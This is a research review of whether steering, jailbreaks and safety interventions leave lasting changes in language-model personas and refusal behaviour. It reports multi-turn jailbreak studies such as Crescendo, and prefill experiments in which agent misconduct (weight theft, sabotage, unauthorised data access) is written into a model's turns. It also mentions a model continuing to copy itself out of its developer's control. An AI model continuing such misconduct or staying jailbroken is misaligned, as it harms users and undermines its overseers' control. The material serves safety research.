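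A steering vector does not seem to move the network into a new state at once. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already turned the vector into a change of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases (seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model), the effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, at about block 18 at the earliest. These were word tasks, so a persona might behave differently, but the result makes it more likely that a lasting change builds up over many tokens.

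### Two small experiments on Qwen

Beckmann and Butlin ran two experiments to find out how a persona carries over from one reply to the next. Both used Qwen 3 32B and conversations in which a user draws out the Aura persona.

In the first experiment, Beckmann and Butlin applied activation capping only while the model was writing, not while it read the user's messages. The cap worked as usual during the model's replies, but during the user's messages the capped and uncapped versions had nearly identical positions on the Assistant Axis. They conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the user while reading, and that the persona is active only while the model writes. If so, the persona stops at every user message, and the model has to form it again for each reply. However, the axis is only one direction, and the model might hold the persona along others while it reads.

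The second experiment tested where the model retrieves the persona from. Qwen read a complete Aura conversation, and the researchers then edited its cache without changing the text. The edit shifted the stored entries along the Assistant Axis by about 15%, in layers 32 to 47, and only at tokens belonging to the model's own replies. Asked "who are you?" ten times, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. A judge model also scored answers to twelve other questions, on subjects such as inner experience and AI safety, from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edit.

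Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary. The ten answers are samples from one conversation, so they reveal little about how often the edit would work in other conversations. The paper leaves further baselines to an online supplement. A comparison with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction is especially important, because such an edit might also move a model out of an unusual persona. The remaining score of 2.1 suggests that something besides the edited entries also carries the persona, perhaps the user's messages.

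If the effect is real, the model's persona depends partly on what it cached for its own earlier words. This wouldn't show that the cache can preserve a persona independently of the text, because rebuilding the cache from the unchanged transcript would undo the edit, and the ghost persona should return.

### Replies as evidence

Bayesian inference offers an explanation of why old replies have this effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as estimating which character it should speak as. Examples in the context add evidence for a persona, and activation steering shifts the prior, which is the estimate before any evidence arrives. Their equation is

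log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, and a is how far one unit of steering moves the log-odds. N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of their evidence, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Log-odds convert to probabilities in the same way as in the earlier example about Hitler facts.

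They tested the equation on five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. Each example contained a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the persona's yes-or-no answer. Contexts contained up to 128 examples. On data held out from the fitting, the equation's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. Results were similar for two other small models and for Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples.

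Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Near this point, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can greatly change the model's behaviour. The predicted crossover points closely matched the measured ones (a correlation of 0.97 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B). This is good evidence that behaviour can change abruptly, but here too a steep curve isn't evidence of a barrier.

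Zhu and Zhu show why steering and added context can have equivalent effects inside a single attention head. Suppose a prompt token with weight w(p) and value v(p) joins a token with weight w(t) and value v(t). The head's output would be the same if steering instead gave the existing token a weight of w(t) + w(p) and a value of

(w(t)v(t) + w(p)v(p)) / (w(t) + w(p))

because the top and bottom of the weighted average would both be unchanged. They prove that, under certain conditions, one steering vector can do this. The match is exact only for some queries and worsens as the query moves away from them.

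The Bayesian account has limits. Very strong steering pushed the models' answers towards chance instead of towards the persona, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma in one direction made it say "yes" more often in an empty context but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. This is a bigger problem for the account, because a fixed shift in the prior can't change sign. After the consciousness conversation, the steering kept roughly its usual effect, so the equation may hold in some conversations and fail in others.

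### A toy case: the steering stops but the replies stay

Bigelow and colleagues gave the model ready-made examples, but in an ordinary conversation the model writes the replies itself. A toy case with invented numbers shows what difference this makes. It uses odds because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds.

Suppose the odds of the persona against the assistant start at 1 to 64 and steering multiplies them by 256. The persona writes a persona-like reply 80% of the time and the assistant does so 20% of the time, so each persona-like reply in the transcript multiplies the odds by 4 and each assistant-like reply divides them by 4. For simplicity, later replies count as much as earlier ones (α = 0).

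| Situation | Odds of the persona | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, no replies yet | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| Steering on, no replies yet | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Steering on, four persona-like replies | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Steering off, the four replies remain | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Steering off, only two of them remain | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Steering off, none of them remain | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

After the steering vector is removed, the four replies written under it keep the persona changed. The toy model infers the persona from the text alone, so it gives these replies as much weight as unsteered ones. An observer who knew about the steering would discount them.

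After three steered replies, the model is equally likely to continue as the persona or as the assistant. It will probably continue as the assistant if steering ends after two replies, and as the persona if steering ends after four. An experimenter who varied only the duration of steering would see the same pattern as in the double well. If later replies counted for less, with α at 0.5, it would take nine replies to make the two equally likely.

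If the conversation continues past the fourth reply with the steering off, the chance that the next reply is persona-like is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A persona-like reply raises the odds of the persona to 16 to 1 (94.1%), and an assistant-like reply lowers them to 1 to 1 (50%). The average probability of the persona stays at exactly 80%, because 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, but the individual conversations separate. After many more replies, about four in five of them will have settled on the persona and the rest on the assistant, with very little doubt in either case.

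### What should happen when someone edits the transcript?

A changed persona may last because it sustains itself, recovering over later replies when something weakens it. Or it may last because the transcript still contains evidence for it, with the model's new replies adding little. Both explanations predict that the model will return to the assistant persona if someone deletes everything that supports the changed one, but they make different predictions about smaller edits.

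| Edit | If the persona sustains itself | If the model only weighs what it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Delete some of its old replies | The persona weakens, then recovers over the next few replies | It weakens and stays weaker |
| Rewrite some of them in the assistant's voice | It recovers from a few rewrites but not from many | It weakens more than after deletion, because the new text counts against it |
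| Attribute some of them to another speaker | It recovers if enough replies still appear to be the model's own | It weakens and stays weaker, because another speaker's words reveal little about the model's character |
| Add neutral turns | It stays at full strength | It stays if the old evidence keeps its weight, and fades if new text crowds it out |

The first reply after an edit can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the persona could be weaker at that point under either. An experimenter has to let the model write several more replies, keeping the user's messages as neutral as possible between the two characters.

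The nearest experiments to these edits concern mistakes and task performance. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. For example, when one user switched to a new method of plotting data, the model kept a setting from the old method. A judge model flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For 96 of these, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new answers, which rules out the length of the conversation alone as the cause. The result is otherwise less striking than it looks, because a model can't repeat a setting it no longer sees, and some mistakes would have disappeared on any second attempt.

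In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse on a task given in pieces than on the same task given all at once. They replaced one old reply at a time with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and let the model write new replies to them. On average, 58% of the replacements made no difference to the final score, 32% improved it and 11% lowered it. The effect was almost uncorrelated with how far the replaced reply was from the end (−0.005), which counts against the idea that old replies steadily lose their influence. Some of the improvement came from giving the model another try, but in a check on Qwen3 14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, than replaying the conversation unedited.

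Whom a text is attributed to affects how a model responds to it, and inference explains only part of this effect. Gemma's weaker response to stories than to conversations makes sense if the model infers what kind of speaker it is. Similarly, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they do correct when the same mistakes come from someone else. But in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models judged an action more leniently when it was placed in their own earlier turn, while merely telling them that they were the author had little effect.

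The position of text in the transcript seems to matter more than any statement about who wrote it, although a reasoner weighing evidence should learn much the same from either cue. This fits with Beckmann and Butlin's success in changing the persona by editing only the model's own tokens. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated filler text as though it had written it.

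The effect of neutral turns is harder to judge. If an attention head gave neutral tokens the same weights as persona tokens, an equal number of them would halve the persona's share of the weighted average. But a head can give neutral tokens very small weights, and then the persona's share falls only slightly. Dilution doesn't seem to explain the failures with Fraile Navarro's heartbeat messages, because it should have grown with the number of messages, and the failure rate did not. Those turns may not have been neutral, since a heartbeat usually gets a fixed acknowledgement and the agent may have taken the exchange as evidence that it was an automated assistant.

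### When the model supplies its own evidence

The two explanations conflict only if the model's new replies add little evidence. In the toy case they add a lot, and ordinary inference then produces something very like a basin. Starting from even odds, ten persona-like replies raise the odds in favour of the persona to about a million to one. One assistant-like reply cuts them to about 262,000 to one, so the model carries on as the persona, and its next few replies will probably restore the earlier odds. The persona would then have lasted beyond the steering and recovered from a small disturbance, so the change would count as an escape.

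Inference explains how the model chooses each reply, and the basin describes where a long series of replies leads. In the double well, a ball stops at the bottom of a valley, but in the toy case the odds in favour of the persona keep growing for as long as the model keeps replying in that persona. The persona should therefore become harder to dislodge as the conversation gets longer, unless later replies count for so little that this growth almost stops.

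The clearest sign that a real model's own output can supply this much evidence comes from long, repetitive tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context included only its most recent turns. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs in models of different sizes but disappears when they reason at length before answering. A changed persona might fade in the same way if the model reasoned about who it was before each reply, although that reasoning could also reinforce the persona.

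Conversations give weaker evidence of strong feedback from the model's own replies. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message has a strong effect, which leaves less room for the model's earlier replies to matter. In the toy case, if every user message divided the persona's odds by 16, the assistant would return within a few turns, even if the model answered in character each time. Whether the persona had a basin would therefore depend on how strongly the user's messages pushed the model back toward the assistant.

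Feedback can also keep a model out of a persona. After Fraile Navarro's agents had disowned Paul, the user contradicted them, and only 13 of 37 went back to chatting normally. The most common response was to treat the correction as part of somebody else's conversation. Each transcript already contained the agent's own reply treating Paul's conversation as something that didn't involve it. That reply may have made the next refusal more likely, but the Claude Code system prompt was also pushing the agent away from Paul. Replacing the reply with neutral text before the user's correction would show how much of the resistance the reply caused.

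## Does a model stay jailbroken after the attack succeeds?

If a jailbreak has moved a model into a new basin, the model should keep answering harmful requests after the attack stops. A withdrawal test needs a harmful request with no attack attached, of a kind that the model refuses in a fresh conversation. A harmless question can't distinguish a jailbroken model from an ordinary one, because both would answer it harmlessly.

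### Plain questions after an attack

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, came close to running this test. They used four single-turn attacks with 320 harmful requests on 15 models, most now several generations old. They then asked another harmful question in plain words, leaving the attack and the model's reply in the context.

When the second question was unrelated to the first, the models gave a harmful answer 20% to 29% of the time on average, depending on the attack. Llama 2 13B answered 1% to 3% of these questions, while Zephyr answered 65% to 72%. We can't tell how much of this is due to the jailbreak persisting without knowing how often the models answer the same plain questions in a fresh conversation. A model as permissive as Zephyr would probably answer many of them anyway. Roughly 10 percentage points of the average also seem to come from conversations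 in which the first attack had failed, so those answers can't show that a jailbreak lasted.

Follow-up questions on the same subject succeeded more often, at 53% to 65%, counting only conversations where the first attack had worked. Many of these questions asked the model to expand on its own answer, for example by explaining how the first step affected the second. Such a question is harmful only because of the earlier answer, so it can't test whether the model would comply with a new harmful request.

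Yang and colleagues also extended some conversations to five turns. Two Llama 2 models answered fewer than 4% of the unrelated second questions but about 80% of the third ones. The 80% figure seems to count only conversations in which the model had answered the second question. These are the few cases where the attack worked unusually well, so the model would often answer the third question even if answering the second had no effect.

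### When the pressure continues

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed much longer conversations, but the simulated user never stopped pursuing the harmful request. They tested three open-weight models on two such requests, with a second copy of the same model playing the user while the first copy wrote 51 replies. The share of safe replies started at 85% to 100% and fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the last.

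The simulated user's messages generally became milder over the conversation, according to the safety classifier, while the models' replies became less safe. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis therefore suspect that earlier requests and concessions influenced the later replies. They also point out that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful aim. For instance, a request to add detail to the previous answer might easily pass the classifier. The decline in safety is good evidence that the conversation history matters, but it doesn't show what the models would have done if the user had given up.

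### What the recovery averages leave out

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave 48 master's students two hours to jailbreak Minerva 7B, a small Italian and English model. The researchers used a safety classifier to label every message and counted a recovery whenever a safe reply followed an unsafe one. Unsafe episodes lasted 1.6 turns on average, and recoveries lasted 3.7.

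These averages cover only conversations that contained a recovery, so they don't show that a jailbroken model generally corrects itself soon. Of the 597 conversations in the analysis, 202 had at least one unsafe reply, and only 87 of those had a recovery. In the other 115, the model was still giving unsafe replies when the conversation ended. Students usually moved on to a new task once an attack had worked, so many conversations ended before the model had much chance to recover. Conversations with a recovery averaged 9.8 turns, compared with about 4 for the whole set.

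Leaving out the unfinished episodes can shorten the average considerably. If a model had a 30% chance of recovering on each turn after an unsafe reply, its unsafe episodes would last 3.3 turns on average. But if every conversation ended three turns after the first unsafe reply, about a third would contain no recovery, and the episodes in the rest would average only 1.8 turns. The average length of recoveries may also be too low, because a recovery is counted as over when the conversation ends.

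Another problem is that the definition of recovery includes harmless answers to harmless messages. In Sorokoletova and colleagues' example conversation, a student tried to get the model to produce racial insults. The model was counted as recovering twice, both times in reply to a message that the classifier had rated as safe, and it gave an unsafe reply in between. A model that was still jailbroken could have behaved the same way.

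The results also depend on the classifier, whose labels matched the organisers' judgements for 77% of conversations. One mistaken "safe" label during an unsafe episode would split the episode in two and create a false recovery. With a larger classifier, whose labels matched theirs less often, unsafe episodes averaged 2.1 turns and recoveries 2.3. For hateful content, the average recovery shrank from 5.8 turns to 2.3. The project's website, *Learning from Mistakes* (Sapienza University of Rome), shows the average time before a recovery rising from 4.3 to 5.4 turns.

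The students could also attack again after the model recovered. If the model then gave another unsafe reply, it may have returned to a jailbroken state, or the new attack may have worked.

### Refusals as a two-state chain

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how well one reply predicts the next when nobody is attacking the model. They tested three small open-weight models (Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B) on six datasets, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset. The datasets covered refusal, hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy (going along with what the user seems to believe). For each reply, they recorded only whether the behaviour was present.

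They treated the results as a Markov chain, a process in which the odds of the next state depend only on the present one. For refusal, the two states are "refused" and "answered". Let *a* be the probability that a refusal follows a refusal, and *b* the probability that an answer follows an answer. The transition matrix is then

| Current reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is an answer |
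|---|---|---|
| Refusal | a | 1 − a |
| Answer | 1 − b | b |

The trace of the matrix is the sum of its diagonal, a + b. If the previous reply made no difference, a refusal would be equally likely after a refusal and after an answer, so a would equal 1 − b and the trace would be 1. A trace above 1 means that a refusal is more likely after a refusal than after an answer.

The trace also gives the speed at which the chain forgets where it started. This speed depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the solutions λ of

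(a − λ)(b − λ) − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0

Multiplying out gives λ² − (a + b)λ + (a + b − 1) = 0, which factors into

(λ − 1)(λ − (a + b − 1)) = 0

One eigenvalue is therefore always 1, and the second is λ₂ = a + b − 1, so the trace equals 1 + λ₂. To see what λ₂ does, let p(t) be the probability of a refusal at turn t. A refusal can follow either kind of reply, so

p(t+1) = a·p(t) + (1 − b)(1 − p(t)) = (1 − b) + λ₂·p(t)

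This settles at a long-run rate of (1 − b)/(1 − λ₂), and the distance from that rate shrinks to λ₂ times its previous value each turn.

On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should mostly refuse, the probability that a refusal follows a refusal (a) averaged 0.90 across the three models, and the probability that an answer follows an answer (b) averaged 0.67. With these averages, a run of refusals lasts 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 turns on average, and a run of answers lasts 1/(1 − 0.67), or about 3. In the long run, 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of replies are refusals. The trace, a + b, is 1.57, so λ₂ is 0.57 and the influence of the starting state halves every ln(0.5)/ln(0.57), or about 1.2, turns.

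| Turns later | Chance of a refusal, starting from a refusal | Chance of a refusal, starting from an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 78% | 72% |

Ten refusals in a row are weak evidence of a deep basin, because the models refuse most of these requests anyway. Without memory, the same 77% refusal rate would produce runs averaging 4.3 refusals and 1.3 answers. Memory makes both kinds of run about 2.3 times as long, but within five turns it hardly matters whether the first reply was a refusal or an answer. A chain that left each state only once in 100 turns would look much more like two basins, since its λ₂ would be 0.98 and the influence of its starting state would take about 34 turns to halve.

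The chain somewhat understates how long a reply keeps affecting the models. Simhi and colleagues found that replies from two and three turns back had a small effect beyond that of the latest reply.

### Similar questions produce similar replies

Even this modest persistence may come from how the questions were arranged rather than from the model. Simhi and colleagues ordered them so that each was followed by the most similar one remaining. A request about weapons would tend to follow another, and a model might refuse both simply because each is about weapons.

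Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose 70% of conversations are about subjects on which the model refuses 98% of requests, and the rest are about subjects on which it refuses 28%. Suppose also that the model's previous replies don't influence its next one. If we pool all the conversations, a refusal follows a refusal with probability 0.90 and an answer follows an answer with probability 0.68, which are almost exactly the published figures.

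When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the SORRY-Bench trace fell from 1.57 to 1.09, which means a refusal was only about 9 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after an answer. On Do-Not-Answer, the other refusal dataset, the trace fell from 1.59 to 1.04. They conclude that a change of topic removes the carryover between replies. The shuffled results fit that explanation, but also the simpler one that most of the original persistence came from the order of the questions.

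A better check is to ask the same question after different replies. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama, using questions that had come up both after a refusal and after an answer. The diagonal entries then summed to about 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer, so there seems to be a small carryover in refusals. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the model's previous reply, because the user's previous question also differed.

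The paper's title, which says that conversational history "geometrically traps" models, refers to a second set of measurements. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations at the first token of each reply, separately for replies with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. On SORRY-Bench, the angle between refusals and answers was 43 to 67 degrees. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the angle between wrong and right answers was only 6 to 14 degrees. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles tended to go with larger traces (a rank correlation of 0.78).

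The correlation is strong, but Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish a cause, and I doubt that the angle holds a model in place. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but left the angles almost unchanged (for Llama on SORRY-Bench, 69 degrees instead of 67). If the angle kept the model in its state, the persistence should have survived the shuffling. The large angle for refusals may partly reflect their wording, since many begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" and the measurement uses the first token. Simhi and colleagues also checked whether a model's activations keep a trace of the old state when its behaviour changes. On SORRY-Bench, the activations turned through about 94% of the full angle, so little trace remained.

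The refusal results cover only small models. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not on refusal, because the companies' filters would have interfered. On one sycophancy dataset, the two models had traces of 1.23 and 1.40, similar to the open-weight average of 1.33.

### Misconduct placed in the model's own turns

In these chains, the previous reply was usually a single refusal or answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a much larger disturbance by writing serious misconduct into the model's earlier turns. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did something like steal model weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. They cut each transcript off partway through the misconduct and had the model under test write the next turn.

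Most recent models usually did not continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing it in about 94% of transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, avoided it in about 58%. Release date predicted the result better than size did, so safety training probably accounts for much of the difference. By contrast, in an earlier test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 would generally continue once it believed it had begun copying itself out of its developer's control.

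However, a model that stops misbehaving has not necessarily recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of transcripts, the highest rate of any model, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. A model that continues with the user's legitimate task without mentioning the misconduct has behaved well for one turn, but it could misbehave again later. The experiment ended after that turn, so it did not test this.

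The models may also have recognised that the earlier turns were not theirs. When Wang and colleagues asked, Opus 4.5 denied having written them in 88% of transcripts. If a model treats the misconduct as somebody else's, the transcript may never have displaced it, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would recover from its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues had no control for this, because it is hard to get a model to produce serious misconduct naturally.

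Their other experiments suggest that a model can return to its usual position without noticing any tampering. They asked models about low-stakes preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then inserted an earlier answer with the opposite preference and had the user ask for a final choice. In 28% of these trials, Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted answer while still accepting it as its own. On ethical questions, it sometimes treated the inserted answer as its own mistake. In one case, the inserted answer was that waking a niece for school is immoral. Opus 4.5 then called it acceptable and described its first response as "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

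Recovery seems to depend on the stakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted the contrary view into Opus 4.5's reasoning rather than into an earlier answer, the model abandoned that view in 49% of low-stakes trials. On questions about ethics and AI power-seeking, it abandoned the view in 87% of trials, although its ability to detect the tampering fell to near chance. This looks like recovery from a small disturbance, and it is some of the best evidence that a model's usual values pull it back. But one inserted passage is a much smaller disturbance than the dozens of turns over which Salmani and Lewis saw safety decline.

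### How earlier turns change the meaning of an answer

A successful jailbreak may not put the model into a harmful state. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several mild-looking messages. They replayed five successful conversations to Llama 3 8B and to a version other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. They kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. They then used a classifier, trained on the models' activations during ordinary harmful and harmless exchanges, to label each token of that answer as harmful or harmless.

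The classifier rated fewer tokens as harmful when the model had more of the conversation in context. In most conversations, restoring just one earlier turn caused a sharp drop. When Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the answer word for word but replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the harmful share rose again.

This is in effect a withdrawal test on the model's representation of the answer, and the change did not last once the earlier turns were removed. In double-well terms, the conversation was holding the changed representation in place, much as the user's wrong arguments sustained the models' errors in *Reset Is Not Recovery*.

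If Crescendo works by making a harmful answer look benign to the model, the model's tendency to refuse may be intact. The model should then refuse a blunt harmful request on another subject, even straight after the attack. Yang and colleagues' low rates for the Llama 2 models are consistent with this, but they used a different kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this prediction.

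Two experiments tested how much the model's own earlier replies contributed. The first put the whole conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's. The classifier's results were nearly identical. The second prevented the final answer from drawing on the earlier replies. In some conversations this made the answer look more harmful. In others it made little difference, which suggests that the user's messages had most of the effect there.

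The first result is surprising because Beckmann and Butlin weakened a persona by editing only the model's own tokens, and Gemma responded differently to conversations and stories. The findings may differ because who wrote a passage is important evidence about what character the model has been playing, but much weaker evidence about whether a description of wartime weapons is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier could also be responding to some other difference between long conversations and the short exchanges it was trained on. Five conversations with one small model and its hardened copy are too few to settle the matter.

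A model's stated views can also recover before its tendency to refuse does. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found that questioning a proposition weakened an internal signal associated with refusal in 99 of 105 samples. When the conversation then reaffirmed the proposition, the model endorsed it again, but the signal recovered only partly. The signal seems to affect behaviour, because shifting the activations along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, while an equally large shift in a random direction restored it in one. With Qwen's information-broker persona, however, the internal measurement returned to normal before the refusals reliably did. A check for recovery therefore has to include a harmful request, because neither the model's stated views nor a single internal measurement reliably shows whether the model will refuse.

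## Does safety steering last after it is withdrawn?

Developers can also push a model towards safe behaviour in the middle of a conversation. The model may then settle back into its assistant basin, or it may behave well only while the intervention is on. One short correction is enough if the change lasts, but otherwise the correction has to stay on for as long as the model runs.

Some safety interventions act at every token, and others act only once. Even an intervention that acts once can leave something behind that keeps influencing the model, so a test of whether its effect lasts depends on exactly what the experimenter removes.

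| Intervention | When it acts | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | At every token | The replies the model wrote under the cap |
| Reminder kept in the transcript | Once, but the model rereads it at every turn | The reminder itself |
| Reminder deleted after one reply | During that reply | The reply |
| Edit to the KV cache | Once, but later tokens still attend to the edited entries | The edited entries, until the software rebuilds the cache |
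| Stored steering vector | Whenever the software adds it back | The replies the model wrote while it was on |

### A cap that never comes off

Activation capping changes a layer's activations, h, by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at that layer (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position the cap allows. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 7, the difference is 2, and the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v, which brings the position up to exactly 5.

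Lu and colleagues chose τ from the positions of 912,000 samples in which the models either played roles or answered as themselves. The 25th percentile gave the best compromise between safety and ability, and it is also roughly the default assistant's average position. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

On 1,100 role-playing jailbreaks, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a good result for such a simple rule, but a 60% cut from the uncapped success rates would still leave 26% to 35% of attacks working. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on these tests, which probably inflates the result a little.

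They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong, sending the same user messages with the cap on. In one of these, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's plan to leave the world behind, but with the cap on it treated the user's messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen still played the information broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused.

Lu and colleagues did not report switching the cap off partway through a conversation. In the double well, the cap is like a wall at, say, −0.8 that x can't pass. Under a push of u = 0.5, x moves right and stops at the wall. If someone removes the wall while the push continues, x continues into the other valley. If the push ends first, x rolls back to −1. The wall can prevent an escape, but it doesn't deepen the valley behind it, so good behaviour with the cap on shows only a displacement held by the cap.

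In a conversation, though, the capped replies would stay in the transcript and might keep the model acting as an assistant after the cap is removed, just as the steered replies maintained the persona in the earlier toy case. An experimenter could test this by applying the cap for the first half of one of these conversations, then removing it and letting the same user continue.

Steering may also fail to recreate a model's natural internal state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared successful steering vectors with the change that worked examples of a task caused in the same activations. The vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and they had little effect when scaled down to natural size. A steered model can apparently give the right answer from an internal state that it would not have reached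 by itself, so a right answer isn't evidence that the state is stable. This may not carry over to safety steering, because the experiments used word tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Capping is also gentler, since it only raises the activations to a value that is normal for the assistant.

### Restarting while the steering is still on

A model that tends to return to its usual behaviour might do so even during steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated concept at every token of the answer. They found the concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, many of which people can recognise. They set the strength of each boost so that first attempts at an answer scored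 about 30 out of 100 on average.

In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

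Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials, so the models don't do this by default. The measure counts only explicit restarts and misses answers that drift back to the subject. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure but dropped it because the judge was too generous. It gave its top-scoring samples an average of 8.2, while people gave them 3.3.

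Under a constant push, a ball in a valley settles at a displaced resting point and stays there. The model did not stay displaced, so something must have strengthened the opposing force partway through the answer. This was most likely the off-topic text itself, which becomes part of the model's input as it writes.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation with a prefilling control, in which they gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as the start of its own answer. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, without the model detecting the steering.

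This control is also a small withdrawal test, because it removes the steering but keeps the text written under it. In at least 86% of cases, the model did not explicitly restart its answer. We can't tell how many of those answers stayed off topic, because a gradual return to the topic doesn't count as an explicit restart.

A second control tested why the model stays on topic after restarting, even though the steering continues. The scores measure relevance, and steering was on in all three conditions.

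| What the steered model was continuing from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text, as long as the corrected part, written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the steering.

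That other half may be smaller than it looks. The experiment used 447 episodes of steering resistance, which the paper defines as restarts that improved on the first attempt. The score of 54.5 would then come from answers selected partly because they had gone well, while the other two scores come from new attempts with no such selection. The comparison would be fairer if the steered model wrote new continuations from the words of each restart.

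McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of trials, and reduced improved answers from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero produced no reduction. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but three-quarters of the restarts remained when they were set to zero. About half of the 26 were more active when the answer matched the question than when it didn't, so they don't look like a simple detector of off-topic text.

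One sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect than removing the features. Instructing Llama 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of restarts to 31.7% and of improved answers to 14.8%. Training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same.

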